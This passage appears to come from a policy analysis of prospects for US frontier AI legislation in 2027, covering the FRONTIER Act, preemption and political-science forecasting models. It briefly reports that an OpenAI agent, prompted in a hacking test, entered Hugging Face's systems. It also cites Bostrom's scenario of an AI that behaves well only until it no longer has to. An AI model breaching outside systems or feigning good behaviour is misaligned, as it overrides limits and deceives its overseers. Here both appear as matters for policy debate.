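However, four months is a short time for this process. The Oil Pollution Act became law almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. The COVID comparison is also weaker than it looks, because scientists still disagree about the virus's origin, while nobody disputes that OpenAI's agent entered Hugging Face's systems.

#### Incidents that people misread

People can also draw the wrong lesson from an incident. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a future in which early AI systems cause accidents, engineers fix each problem by making the systems more capable, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion could badly mislead them if a sufficiently capable system behaved well only until it no longer had to.

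Policymakers can also overestimate the danger an incident reveals. OpenAI had prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking in its test, so the breach is weaker evidence about ordinary use than some headlines implied. A government that overreacts could block useful systems or concentrate control in a few agencies. The June export controls show that an executive under pressure may choose a tool because it is available rather than because it suits the problem.

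A prepared bill offers limited protection against this. It can be a more careful option, but it was written before the incident and may have been designed for a different one. Lieu's bill, which excludes structured tests, would be an example if that exclusion meant it did not cover the breach that made it prominent.

#### Incidents that come too late

The most serious objection is that the first incident alarming enough to move Congress may already be a catastrophe. Even a useful warning could leave too little time to pass a law and put it into effect. If the FRONTIER Act became law in July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until January 2028 to write its main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. Licensing auditors and completing the first audits would take longer. Railroads took 12 years to finish installing train control after the law required it.

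How much this matters depends on how fast AI progresses, and experts disagree widely about that. Congress has time to learn from several incidents if the most dangerous capabilities are decades away, but if they are two years away, even a law passed quickly may come after them. The shorter timeline strengthens the case for preparing early and for passing a law before a worse incident, rather than saving the draft for one.

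### What the models predict for 2027

The FRONTIER Act and its rivals will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. Democrats will choose the committee chairs in the next Congress.

The window model gives the most encouraging forecast for getting a bill onto the agenda. The election changed who sits in Congress, proposals exist and at least two well-placed House members want to promote them. Some competition for control of the subject has already begun. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

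Getting a bill past the president looks much harder. If every Democrat were in favour, a bill would need no Republican votes in the House and four in the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's position is hard to determine. In February 2026 his White House called a Utah bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers "unfixable". Since then he has ordered voluntary reviews, restricted Anthropic's models and signed the accord. If he insists that federal law prevent states from setting stricter rules, and House Democrats insist that it allow them to, no bill can satisfy both and current law stays in place. A deal would need a narrow form of preemption that both sides can accept, or concessions on another subject.

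State politics could change what companies will accept. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass stricter AI laws, developers will lose more by delaying federal legislation, much as a worsening crisis makes delay more harmful in a war of attrition. Carmakers accepted federal emissions limits in similar circumstances, but they expected the federal rules to override state ones.

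Democrats have a reason to limit the emergency powers now, because Trump's commerce secretary would hold them until January 2029. Neither party knows who will hold them after that, so a later starting date might make agreement easier, although it would leave the government without the powers until then.

| Model | Forecast for the 2027–28 Congress | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy windows | A House committee marks up a frontier AI bill in 2027 | No markup by the end of 2027 |
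| Focusing events | Attention to the July breach fades, and a new incident helps most if a bill is close to passing | A harmful new incident leaves an almost finished bill no closer to passing |
| Veto points and pivots | Any law that passes has terms that Trump will sign | Congress overrides a veto |
| Advocacy coalitions | Both sides keep their views on preemption and compromise on details such as audits | Leading companies or safety groups reverse their position on preemption without a major shock |
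| War of attrition | Companies accept weaker preemption as stricter state laws multiply | They keep demanding a ceiling as their costs from state laws rise |

At a panel on 1 December, Butler said he did not expect a president to sign an AI bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Three speakers are a small sample, but their forecasts were similar even though they disagree about preemption.
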